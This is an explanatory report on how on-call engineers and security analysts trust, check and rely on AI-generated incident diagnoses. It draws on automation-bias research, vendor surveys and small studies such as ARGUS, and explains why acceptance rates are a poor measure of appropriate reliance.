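# How on-call engineers trust and check AI diagnoses of incidents

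## What an on-call engineer decides when an AI diagnosis arrives

Companies that run online services keep an engineer on call at all hours. When a service fails or degrades, monitoring software pages that engineer, who then diagnoses and contains the incident. Some on-call engineers are site reliability engineers (SREs), whose main job is to keep production systems working. Others are software developers who take turns being on call. In a large incident, an incident commander coordinates the responders. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner interviewed six engineers for *ARGUS* (2026), a study of an AI diagnostic assistant. The number of incidents these engineers handled ranged from none to about thirty a month.

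Diagnosis mostly means reading telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. Logs are lines of text programs write as they work, metrics are numbers sampled over time (memory in use, requests per second), and traces record the path of a single request from one service to the next. The engineer looks for the root cause, the fault that set off everything else. Services depend on other services, so symptoms can appear far from their true cause, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) points out.

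AI agents built on large language models can now make a first attempt at diagnosing an incident. When an alert fires, the agent queries the telemetry and posts an AI diagnosis, a statement of the probable cause, often before the on-call engineer has started investigating. The engineer then has to decide what to do with the diagnosis.

### One incident, from page to fix

Take an invented case. At 02:47 an alert fires because 8% of requests to an online shop's checkout service are failing. By 02:51 the engineer has her laptop open, and an AI report is already in the incident channel, the chat room where responders work. It contains:

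- a cause: the software release that began rolling out at 02:31 leaks memory, and copies of the service crash when they run out of it
- evidence: log lines recording the crashes, a graph of memory use climbing since 02:35, and the release's entry in the deployment history
- a confidence label: "high"
- a recommended fix: roll back to the previous release.

Real reports have much the same parts. ARGUS works on Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across many machines. Its reports open with a plain explanation of the alert, then give the root cause, a list of evidence with each item labeled by source, numbered fixes, and a confidence label. A list at the bottom, collapsed by default, shows which data queries succeeded and which failed. The template in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) also has a "verification" section on how to confirm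 that the issue is resolved.

Two of these parts are easy to misread: the confidence label and the proposed fix. ARGUS computes the label by rule, from the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and the number of other kinds of source that contributed, such as past incidents or runbooks (written procedures for handling a type of alert). If every query succeeds and two kinds of source contribute, the label is "Very High". The label describes how well the search for evidence went, so a diagnosis labeled "Very High" can still name the wrong cause. An engineer has to judge the fix separately from the diagnosis. In one ARGUS test, the agent correctly found that a program's image (its packaged copy) did not exist under the given name, but then proposed a command that queried the wrong image store.

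Suppose the diagnosis in the checkout incident is wrong. At 02:30 a nightly reporting job started and took nearly all the database connections. Checkout requests now pile up in memory as they wait for a free connection, and the service crashes. Every item in the evidence list is accurate, but the release is unrelated to the crash.

The engineer has roughly four options.

The engineer can act on the report and roll back. A rollback restarts every copy of the service, which throws away the piled-up requests, so the errors stop for perhaps ten minutes and then return. During those ten minutes the diagnosis looks confirmed, and a verification step that only checks whether the errors have stopped would pass.

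The engineer can check the diagnosis against the system or its telemetry before acting. For example, if the diagnosis blames crashes on a new release that has reached only half of the software's running copies, she can see whether copies on the old version are crashing too. If they are, the release cannot be the only cause. This check is quick for someone who knows where to look, but many other checks take longer.

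The engineer can set the report aside and work through her own routine. Here she loses little time by doing so, because the AI was wrong. If it had been right, she would have spent that time rediscovering the diagnosis already on her screen.

Or she can wake a colleague who knows the database. But if she starts by saying "it looks like the release", the colleague may also start from the AI's hypothesis and stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

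In this story, the engineer checks the diagnosis, sees old copies crashing, asks what else changed around 02:30, and stops the reporting job at 03:12. Engineers can also combine the options. One might reasonably start the rollback, because it takes little effort and can be undone, and check the diagnosis while it runs. She would be applying the fix without having accepted the diagnosis, and a record of her actions alone would not show whether she believed it.

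### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The engineer's trust in the AI does not by itself determine which option she takes. Trust is her belief about how dependable the AI is, while reliance is what she does with its output. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision. An engineer who distrusts the AI may follow its report at three in the morning because she has no better idea, and one who trusts it may still check the report because a checkout outage costs money every minute.

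People's stated trust in an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

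When reliance goes wrong in the direction of too much, the usual name for it is automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe people favouring a system's output even in the face of contradictory information. The term is older than language models and comes out of research on aviation, where Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, separated two kinds of error:

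1. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive without verifying it, or in spite of other information that contradicts it.
2. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

In the checkout incident, the engineer would make a commission error by rolling back on the strength of the AI report, and an omission error by never looking at the database because the report doesn't mention it. Commission errors are easier to see afterwards because the record shows an action and a time stamp, while an omission leaves no entry.

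In the *ARGUS* interviews, one engineer described a real incident that could easily have led to an error of omission. A scheduled job had failed, and the agent correctly found that the system could not fetch the program's image. The underlying cause was that a clean-up policy at the cloud provider had deleted the image. The agent had no access to that part of the provider's systems, and nothing in its report made the gap evident. A responder who took the report as complete would have missed the clean-up policy.

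People can also show automation bias when they underestimate the machine's accuracy. In Skitka's study, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation with the help of an automated aid. They estimated that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.92 out of 6 wrong directives, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

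### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

A company that deploys a diagnostic agent will probably want to know how often its engineers accept the diagnosis. That number is easy to collect and hard to interpret. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and an engineer can accept or reject it, so there are four outcomes:

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis is right** | appropriate acceptance | underreliance |
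| **Diagnosis is wrong** | overreliance | appropriate rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong diagnoses that the engineer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right diagnoses that she does not use. The two rates have different denominators, and most of the confusion about them comes from ignoring this.

Now an invented example. An AI diagnoses 100 incidents and is right in 70. Two engineers see all of them.

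| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted (of 70) | 65 | 63 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 30) | 20 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 69% |
| Overreliance | 67% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 10% |

A and B treat right diagnoses almost identically, though B rejects two more of them than A does. They differ mainly on the 30 wrong diagnoses, of which A follows 20 and B follows 6. A dashboard that tracks acceptance doesn't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so it makes A look like an engineer who has adopted the new tool and B like one who needs persuading.

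The acceptance rate hides the difference because it blends two numbers into one:

acceptance rate = 0.70 × (share of right diagnoses accepted) + 0.30 × (share of wrong diagnoses accepted)

The acceptance rate alone doesn't determine how many right and how many wrong diagnoses an engineer accepted. An engineer C who reads nothing and accepts 69 of the 100 diagnoses at random would accept, on average, about 48 right ones and 21 wrong ones. C would have the same acceptance rate as B and an overreliance of 69%. An acceptance rate of 69% is compatible with any level of overreliance from 0 to 100%. The rate is slightly more informative when it exceeds the AI's accuracy, because anyone who accepts 85 diagnoses when only 70 are right must have accepted at least 15 wrong ones. But a company can only use this if it knows how often its AI is right.

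How often people follow an AI also doesn't determine how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they reject only correct recommendations, to 100%, if they reject only wrong ones.

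Real people sit somewhere between B and C. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong. Another group also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation, and followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong. Final accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, which looks like progress until one notices that the gap between the two rates hardly moved. The second group mostly just agreed more often, and agreeing with a mostly right adviser raises the score. (Both groups would have done better still by accepting everything, which would have scored 75%.)

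The useful measure is therefore the gap between the two rates, which is zero for C, 26 percentage points for A and 70 for B. A large gap means that the engineer had some information about which diagnoses were wrong. It does not prove that she checked, because she may have recognised an old fault from memory. To know whether engineers check, someone has to observe what they open and query before they act.

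This table is harder to apply to incidents. First, it needs a rule for what counts as "right". The agent that found the missing image but not the policy that deleted it could go in either row. Second, the used-car question has only two answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but an engineer who rejects a wrong diagnosis of an outage still has to find the reporting job. Third, an engineer can agree with the AI without relying on it. If she already suspected the release before reading the report, her acceptance shows little about the AI's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first judgement matches the advice. The table can also miss omission errors, since a fault that no diagnosis mentions gives the engineer nothing to accept or reject.

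### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have four main ways of studying all this, and each captures a different part of it.

Surveys collect what many engineers say they believe and do. They are reasonable evidence of trust but weak evidence of reliance, because the two correlate only loosely. Interviews reach fewer people but bring out reasons, habits and particular cases like the deleted image, which nobody writing a questionnaire would have thought to ask about. Interviews still depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit.

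Deployment records from companies that run these agents on live incidents can show how often engineers open a report or mark it as useful, and what happens to the mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average time from the start of an incident to its resolution. The records cover real decisions with real stakes, but they often lack a verdict on each diagnosis, which is needed to fill in the four cells. A fall in MTTR is also hard to credit to the AI if the mix of incidents changed in the same months.

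In experiments, researchers know whether the advice is right because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Many experiments also record the participant's own answer before showing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such data to count acceptance only where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, so coincidental agreement is not counted as acceptance. It counts right and wrong advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, but 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, which limits what they show about on-call engineers. Most also asked for a first answer before showing the advice, whereas an on-call engineer may well read the AI's answer first.

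An experiment that showed working engineers both right and wrong diagnoses of planted faults would avoid most of these problems. The *ARGUS* study comes close to this design. Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system, so they knew the true causes, and showed on-call engineers some of the resulting reports. But the agent had named the correct cause in all ten cases, so the study couldn't test whether engineers would accept a wrong diagnosis.

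## How much engineers say they trust AI diagnoses

The *ARGUS* interviews reached six engineers. Surveys published in 2026 give a much broader picture of what the field says about AI diagnosis, since they reached more than 6,000 people who run or manage production systems. But nearly all of them were paid for by companies that sell observability software (tools for collecting and searching telemetry), paging systems, or diagnostic agents. Few of the published figures measure trust in a diagnosis, and several that seem to do so measure something else.

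### Splunk's survey and the "verification tax"

The largest survey is *State of Observability 2026* (2026) by Splunk, an observability company owned by Cisco. In February and March 2026, the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries, from developers and SREs up to chief information officers. Cisco published the results in October. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% of respondents frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. Cisco's press release, *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), reports that 20% use agents "all the time" to diagnose root causes. Both figures probably come from one question with a scale of frequencies, with the 62% combining the top answers.

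Help Net Security also reports that more than half of respondents have no way to measure whether the agents are right. Cisco, however, wrote in its press release that 56% are unable to measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". An AI workload is any AI program a company runs, including customer chatbots as well as diagnostic agents, so the 56% is weak evidence about diagnoses.

The same goes for the survey's figures on hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. Of the respondents, 85% say visibility into hallucinations is important, and 58% say they are effective at it. Some may have been thinking of a shopping assistant rather than a tool that diagnoses incidents. The 58% is also hard to rely on, because teams don't know how many made-up answers they have missed.

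Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 86% of respondents think agents help them detect problems sooner, with 36% calling the improvement significant. Another 14% had a worse experience, which Help Net Security describes as slower recovery and Infosecurity Magazine describes as more difficulty detecting and resolving issues. Both link this complaint to the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, known as the "verification tax".

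In the checkout incident, the tax would be the minutes the engineer spends finding out whether copies on the old version are crashing too. She spends that time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, since she can't know which until she has looked. An engineer who never checks spends no time on this, and might well tell a surveyor that AI has made her faster. So a team that reports slower recovery may have a poor agent, careful engineers, or both. The word "tax" also makes checking sound like pure loss, when it is the main way to discover that a diagnosis is wrong before acting on it.

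Sahinaz Safari, who leads AI for Splunk's observability business, compares an agent to a new hire who needs more oversight at the start. The extra oversight may therefore be temporary, but a single survey can't show that, and the previous edition is little help. BetaNews' *Observability data drives key decisions on customer experience and more* (2025) reports that 76% of 1,855 respondents regularly used AI-powered observability in 2025, and that 60% predicted a positive effect on troubleshooting and root cause analysis. Neither figure matches the 2026 question about relying on agents, so the difference between 76% and 62% is not evidence of a decline.

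### Help with diagnosis is welcome, autonomous action less so

Grafana Labs (2026), another observability company, collected 1,363 responses from engineers, SREs and technology leaders in 76 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. It asked how valuable it would be if AI could do various jobs, and Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) gives the answers:

- 91% see value in help with root cause and correlation analysis
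- 77% see value in autonomous actions, such as automatic fixes
- 4–5% are skeptical of each of the other jobs, against 15% for autonomous actions.

These numbers are weaker evidence of approval than they look, because the 91% includes people who answered "somewhat valuable" and the question concerns an AI that does the job. An engineer can want a correct diagnosis without believing that the one they've been given is correct. Grafana Labs acknowledges that it designed the survey to learn what people want from AI, whatever tool they have.

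Its question about explanations comes closer to measuring trust. 95% of respondents think it important that AI tools explain their reasoning, for instance by showing sources, queries or confidence levels, though this figure again includes those who answered "somewhat important". Skeptics were the most likely to call explanations critical, but the most enthusiastic respondents wanted them too. When asked what would most likely keep them from using AI for critical tasks, respondents most often chose the amount of context they would have to type in by hand (26%). This suggests that inconvenience, as well as distrust, can keep people from using an AI.

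PagerDuty, whose software pages on-call engineers, had Wakefield Research survey 1,000 business and IT decision-makers and senior developers. *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (PagerDuty, 2026) reports that 59% of organizations actively use AI in operations, and 44% require human involvement when AI remediates customer-facing systems. Eric Johnson, the company's chief information officer, writes in *Why AI Is the Differentiator for Operationally Resilient Organizations* that confidence is higher for incident analysis than for activities that directly affect customers. He gives no percentage, but his claim fits Grafana Labs' results. People seem more willing to accept an AI's diagnosis than to let it carry out the recommended fix.

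### Executives and engineers give different answers

In February 2026, NeuBird AI, which sells a diagnostic agent, surveyed 1,039 people at organizations with at least 100 employees. About 20% were top executives, 40% were IT and engineering leaders, and 40% were practitioners such as software engineers and SREs. *New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk* (2026) reports that 74% of the executives said their organization actively uses AI for incident management, compared with 39% of the practitioners. It also reports that 35% of executives and 12% of practitioners said AI has significantly reduced toil, meaning repetitive operational work. Of the practitioners who use AI tools, 28% said the tools changed their workload by less than 10%.

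Those shares imply roughly 208 executives and 416 practitioners. If both were random samples, the margin of error on the 35-point gap would be about 8 points, so chance alone would not explain it.

NeuBird AI's plausible explanation is that executives report what the company has bought or decided, while practitioners report what is running where they work. Both groups could also be describing the same deployment accurately. If one team in ten has a diagnostic agent, the executive who approved it would say yes, and most engineers on the other nine teams would say no. The executives may also have come from different companies than the practitioners. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and each would affect how to interpret a headline adoption figure.

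The mix of executives and practitioners in a survey can change its adoption figure even when the companies are the same. If both groups answered as they did in NeuBird AI's survey, a sample with equal numbers of each would put adoption at 56.5%, close to PagerDuty's 59%. A sample with three practitioners for every executive would put it at about 48%.

Managers were less satisfied in a survey by Dynatrace (2026), also an observability company. It covered 919 leaders, managers and supervisors at enterprises with revenues of at least $500 million, and ran between October 2025 and January 2026. AI was generally meeting their expectations for reliability and developer productivity, but it had less effect than they expected on costs and MTTR. This is compatible with Splunk's 86%, which is about detecting a problem, whereas MTTR also includes the time taken to resolve it. A manager who expected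 recovery times to halve would also be disappointed by a cut of a fifth.

### Why people use an AI they do not trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Of the sources here, the survey is the closest to an independent check, although the company has an interest in the subject because its business is knowledge that humans have written and reviewed. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says the survey found that roughly 80 to 85% of developers use or are considering AI tools, but only about 30% trust their output, down from about 40% a year earlier. The 30% figure covers AI output in general, so it doesn't measure trust in incident diagnoses.

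The same people can both use AI and distrust it. If 80% use or are considering AI and 70% don't say they trust it, at least 50% must be in both groups (80 + 70 − 100). In Splunk's figures, 62% rely on agents frequently for root causes and 83% are concerned about the unintended consequences of AI agents, so at least 45% must be in both groups, assuming every respondent answered both questions. The share who rely on agents frequently and also can't measure response quality could be from 18% to 56%.

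An engineer who expects the AI to be wrong four times in ten can still sensibly open every report, because reading one takes a minute and a correct lead might save her half an hour.

Teams also choose jobs for the AI where mistakes do little harm. Help Net Security reports that agents are commonly used to find root causes, tune alerts and draft runbooks. Writing new code is the least common use, and about a quarter of respondents never give it to an agent. An engineer can roll back a bad alert threshold in a minute. A wrong diagnosis does little harm if she treats it as a suggestion, but it could add perhaps an hour to the outage if she acts on it and stops investigating.

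Engineers often don't choose the tool. If the company has set up an agent that posts in the incident channel whenever an alert fires, every responder counts as a frequent user, including those who scroll past its posts.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

Survey results that are unflattering to AI deserve as much suspicion as the flattering ones, because vendors can benefit from publishing bad news about AI. Splunk sells software for monitoring AI agents, so its finding that respondents struggle to catch hallucinations helps its sales. Dynatrace's release presents the disappointing MTTR result alongside its plan to buy Arize, a company whose software evaluates AI systems. NeuBird AI announced $19.3 million in funding and launched a new agent on the day it published its survey. These interests don't make the numbers false, and outside firms did the fieldwork for Splunk, PagerDuty and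 Dynatrace.

The samples are a bigger difficulty for anyone interested in on-call engineers:

| Survey | Who answered | Period | Nearest result to trust in a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 2,050 practitioners, managers and executives | Feb–Mar 2026 | how often people use agents to find root causes |
| Grafana Labs | 1,363 engineers, SREs and technology leaders | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | how valuable AI help with root causes would be |
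| PagerDuty | 1,000 decision-makers and senior developers | published Mar 2026 | which tasks require a human |
| Dynatrace | 919 leaders, managers and supervisors | Oct 2025–Jan 2026 | whether AI met expectations on MTTR |
| NeuBird AI | 1,039 executives, IT leaders and practitioners | Feb 2026 | whether the organization uses AI for incidents |

PagerDuty surveyed only people ranked senior developer or above, which leaves out the junior engineers who may have the most trouble judging a diagnosis. Dynatrace reports that half of SREs use AI for automated incident response, but everyone in its sample is a leader, manager or supervisor. Grafana Labs surveyed more of the engineers this report is about, but it recruited them online and at industry events, including some of its own, and people who attend observability conferences may be unusually keen on new tools.

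"Trust" means different things in different surveys. PagerDuty found in September 2025 that 81% of 1,500 executives trust AI agents to act in a crisis such as an outage. The executives were answering about permission to act, while the developers behind Stack Overflow's 30% were answering about the quality of output, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some of the gap between executives and engineers may still be real, given NeuBird AI's results. PagerDuty's 2026 press release links revenue growth to growing trust in AI, but the figures behind the claim are for adoption (61% of companies with growing revenue use AI, against 55% of the rest). Security concerns are also sometimes mixed in with trust, though an engineer could worry about what data an agent can reach and still think its diagnoses are excellent. In Atlassian's *2025 State of AI Incident Management Report* (2025), a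 survey of over 500 developers and IT professionals in the US, 74% named security risks as a top barrier to expanding AI use.

Even a well-worded question about trust would not measure behaviour, which can differ greatly from stated trust, as Skitka's students showed. Splunk's "rely on" wording has a similar limit, because it records how often people use an agent but not what they do with its answers. In the invented example of 100 diagnoses, Engineers A and B would both truthfully tick "frequently", although A follows far more of the wrong diagnoses.

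A more useful survey would ask engineers what cause the AI gave for each of their last few incidents, what the cause turned out to be, and what they looked at before acting. The answers would still depend on memory, but researchers could compare them with the incident records.

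## How engineers use AI diagnoses at work

Direct evidence of what engineers do with AI diagnoses comes from a few small studies. Some researchers interviewed engineers or asked them to rate sample reports, and others kept records while a team used an agent on live work. These studies cover far fewer people than the surveys, but they concern specific reports about specific failures. The *ARGUS* study, which grew out of a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, is the closest to on-call work. The engineers in the study came from a partner company that chose to stay anonymous.

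### How ARGUS reaches a diagnosis

ARGUS starts when an alert arrives in the company's incident channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. It first collects runbooks that share keywords with the alert, up to three similar past incidents, and notes on the relevant part of the system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chooses a query, reads the result, and either queries again or writes its report. It can check metrics, logs, the state of the Kubernetes cluster, and the messaging system that carries data between services. Its credentials are read-only, so it can't restart or change anything.

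Two safeguards limit guesswork. The model is instructed to write "Unknown" where it has no evidence, and the software rejects reports based on too little evidence. For example, if a program keeps crashing, the agent must retrieve both the program's state and its logs before it can submit a cause. The finished report appears as a reply under the alert.

Senja and colleagues tried this on ten faults they planted in a test cluster, such as a storage volume filling up or a health check written to always fail. Three of the faults set off the same alert for different reasons, so the agent couldn't identify their causes from the alert's name alone. It named the right cause every time, even though seven of its 82 queries failed because it lacked permissions or credentials.

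A score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers ran each fault only once and an agent that is right three times in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

### What six on-call engineers made of the reports

The researchers then showed six engineers a selection of these reports and asked how useful and clear the reports were, and how much time they would save. The engineers included an SRE who specialises in incident response, an engineer who had joined three months earlier, and a manager who now deals only with the aftermath of incidents. At least one had also used ARGUS on a real incident.

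All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six said the recommended fixes were the part they questioned. One said they would trust the report fully if it left out the fixes, because it would then only describe what was happening. None said they trusted the tool unconditionally.

An engineer who uses a diagnosis as a first hypothesis relies on it fairly little, because she can drop it, but she could still anchor on it. In the checkout incident, an engineer who reads the AI's report first starts with the release and checks the database only if she finds a reason to. The interviews can't show how readily these six engineers would have changed their minds.

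Four of the six participants found the reports too dense to read under stress. They wanted a summary of one or two sentences at the top, the affected service in bold or as a link, and less repetition between the cause and its explanation. One participant noticed during the interview that they routinely scroll to the summary table first, then go back to the beginning. Shortening the report would easily fix these problems, but it would also make it easier for readers to stop reading before they reach the evidence.

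The engineers estimated that ARGUS saves them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar parts of the system and two to five minutes on routine alerts, though nobody timed the savings. The newcomer said that a report on the messaging system, which was entirely new to them, gave them enough background to see the misconfiguration and choose a next step. A senior engineer said the tool adds little when they already recognise an alert. If these estimates are roughly right, ARGUS saves the most time where engineers are least able to notice a wrong diagnosis.

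Some of the benefit came before engineers began investigating. One participant could assess an alert outside working hours and decide whether to escalate it without opening a laptop. Another skipped the usual Kubernetes check and went straight to the cloud provider's console because the report had named the missing image.

An engineer tells a similar story in *Claude on call*, Anthropic's account of how it uses Claude when the software that tests and releases its code fails. A colleague messaged him at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests weren't running. In the past he would have spent an hour at his laptop, but this time he asked Claude in the chat. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and judged it safe to switch back. The engineer asked his colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude reported that the rules skipping the tests were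 gone and the error rate was normal.

He mentions no check of his own before the change. Going ahead without one may have been sensible, since a flag is easy to flip back. The disappearance of the skip rules is better confirmation than a drop in errors alone, but the same agent supplied both the diagnosis and the confirmation. He writes that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but doesn't say how often. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the story.

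All the *ARGUS* participants wanted the agent to earn more authority in steps, and none proposed full autonomy. They would begin with a fixed list of permitted commands, then allow changes that can only narrow access rights, and have an engineer approve actions before they run. ZenML's *AI Agents for Autonomous Incident Investigation and Mitigation in Large-Scale Infrastructure*, a second-hand summary of a Meta engineer's talk, describes a similar progression in which Meta's agents start out read-only and move on to small, reversible changes once they have proved reliable.

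The *ARGUS* findings come from one on-call team at one site. The participants' own organisation had helped to develop the tool, which may have made them judge it more kindly, although they criticised it freely. The larger problem is that the reports they saw named the right cause, so their trust may have been warranted, and the study couldn't test how they would treat a wrong diagnosis.

### Trusted diagnosis, doubted fix

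The fixes were somewhat worse than the diagnoses, but the gap was small and hardly explains why all six engineers doubted the fixes. After a practising on-call engineer had decided the final scores, eight of the ten diagnoses fully met the researchers' standard for correctness and two partly met it. Of the ten sets of fixes, seven were concrete enough to carry out as written, one partly was, and two were not. In one of those two, the agent listed general connection checks without giving any commands.

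The consequences of a mistake probably matter more. A wrong diagnosis loses an engineer time, but a wrong command can make the outage worse. Choosing a fix also depends on information missing from telemetry, such as whether customers can tolerate a midday restart. An engineer could reasonably want stronger evidence for a command than for a diagnosis, even if the AI were equally accurate at both.

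*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), an older study from Microsoft, found the opposite pattern in engineers' ratings. Researchers interviewed 25 engineers who had each resolved a recent incident, and showed them causes and mitigation steps that several models, most of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, had generated for that incident. The engineers picked the most relevant suggestion from each OpenAI model and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The average of each engineer's highest rating was 3.52 for causes and 4.04 for mitigations.

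But these engineers already knew what had broken and what had fixed it, and no service depended on their ratings. The ratings are reasonable evidence about the suggestions but don't show much about what an engineer would risk during an outage. The two results are compatible because engineers can rate an AI's fixes highly in hindsight and still worry about running them during an incident.

### What security analysts kept and what they changed

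Records of what people did with an AI's reports are better evidence of use than ratings are. The most detailed records come from security operations centres, which watch organisations' networks for intrusions. Analysts there work through alerts much as on-call engineers do, but they mostly decide whether an alert is an attack or something harmless. Most alerts are harmless, and the analysts often have no outage to resolve quickly.

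*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied such a centre at a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built an AI companion during 14 months of fieldwork. For the last four months they offered it to experienced colleagues, who could choose whether to use it. Given a ticket, the companion looks up the suspicious address, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst then files a report under their own name.

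The researchers compared the AI draft with the filed report on 108 tickets from six analysts. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). They rarely did much editing. They kept at least 95% of the draft on 59 tickets, and most of the reports that kept little of it were close to complete rewrites.

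At first sight this resembles the *ARGUS* split, with analysts keeping the investigation and deleting the advice. The published counts, combined, give a more complicated picture:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst changed it to | Action deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | benign (26), malicious (2) | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | benign (7), uncertain (1) | 10 |

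Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 28 were cases where the companion hadn't given a definite verdict. When it did give one, analysts agreed 60 times out of 68, or 88%. The changed verdicts also explain most of the deleted actions, because an analyst who decides that an alert is harmless has no reason to act on it. So the security data are only weak evidence that analysts generally distrust AI recommendations. They fit a simpler explanation, that analysts made a judgement where the companion hadn't.

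The companion often lacked local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that analysts closed as benign involved traffic from a service that makes a private computer reachable over the internet. Such traffic might be alarming on a company network, but students on a university network use these services all the time. The analysts knew this, but none of the companion's tools could have provided that information.

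Analysts also overruled the companion when it was plainly wrong. One alert linked to a known malware sample as background documentation, and the companion wrote as if the malware were on the computer in question. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. In the other six outright conflicts, either verdict was defensible. Most were disagreements about how to classify suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked.

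As the top row of the table shows, analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts and never added an action the companion hadn't recommended. They may have been right each time, since most alerts are harmless. But a centre can miss an intrusion if it accepts a wrong benign verdict, and nobody independently reworked the tickets to look for one. Agreement in this study means that the analyst reached the same verdict as the companion after seeing the companion's verdict.

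The companion became popular only after the researchers changed how it presented evidence. At first it reported the results of its lookups as text, and analysts didn't want to accept them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Analysts used the companion on three tickets in the roughly four weeks before that change and on 105 in the roughly nine weeks after it. In the last four weeks of the usage record, they used it on almost half of the centre's tickets. Other things also changed during those months, including the report layout and the analysts' own custom instructions, so the increase can't be attributed to the screenshots alone.

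A screenshot shows that a lookup happened and what it returned, and the model can't fake one because it only writes text. But the result may not support the diagnosis. In the checkout incident, a screenshot of the memory graph would be genuine even though the release didn't cause the incident.

Two analysts felt differently about the same tool. Towards the end, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The other, asked what it would take to trust it more, said they "would need to see the pathway" by which it reached its conclusion. These two analysts handled 81 of the 108 tickets, so the percentages above largely reflect their habits.

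The analyst who wanted to see the pathway was also the fastest of the three main users. This analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, including the companion's running time, and had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. The interface shows each query and its raw result, but Banstola and colleagues don't report how often anyone read them.

### Using the evidence without accepting the cause

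Some software testers do something similar to the analysts, who keep the findings and replace the verdict. Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices every night, and its engineers search the logs when a test fails. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) showed six practitioners AI reports on two real test failures. Finding the cause of a failed test is similar to diagnosing an incident, except that no customer is waiting.

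Each practitioner rated two reports on each of two failures, one from a single agent and the other from several agents working together. They scored each report on six qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trust. The ratings were slightly positive overall, but trust ratings ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. The single agent's report had the higher median on every quality for one failure, and the multi-agent report did for the other. Participants generally said they couldn't tell the two designs apart, so they were probably reacting to the individual reports rather than to the designs.

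Nobody had independently established the cause of either failure, so the trust ratings can't show whether engineers were right to trust or doubt the reports. A low rating could come from an engineer who spotted a mistake or from one who distrusted a correct report. The researchers know roughly which column of the four-outcome table each engineer leaned towards, but not which row applies, because they don't know whether the report was correct.

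In the group discussion, participants repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts of the reports, because it pointed them to the relevant log lines before they had decided whether to accept the proposed cause. As with ARGUS, they found the reports of little use for simple or familiar failures and more useful for unfamiliar ones. They also worried about being steered away from the right place to look. One said that if the agent describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there." Jansson and colleagues add that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after the engineer has put the report aside.

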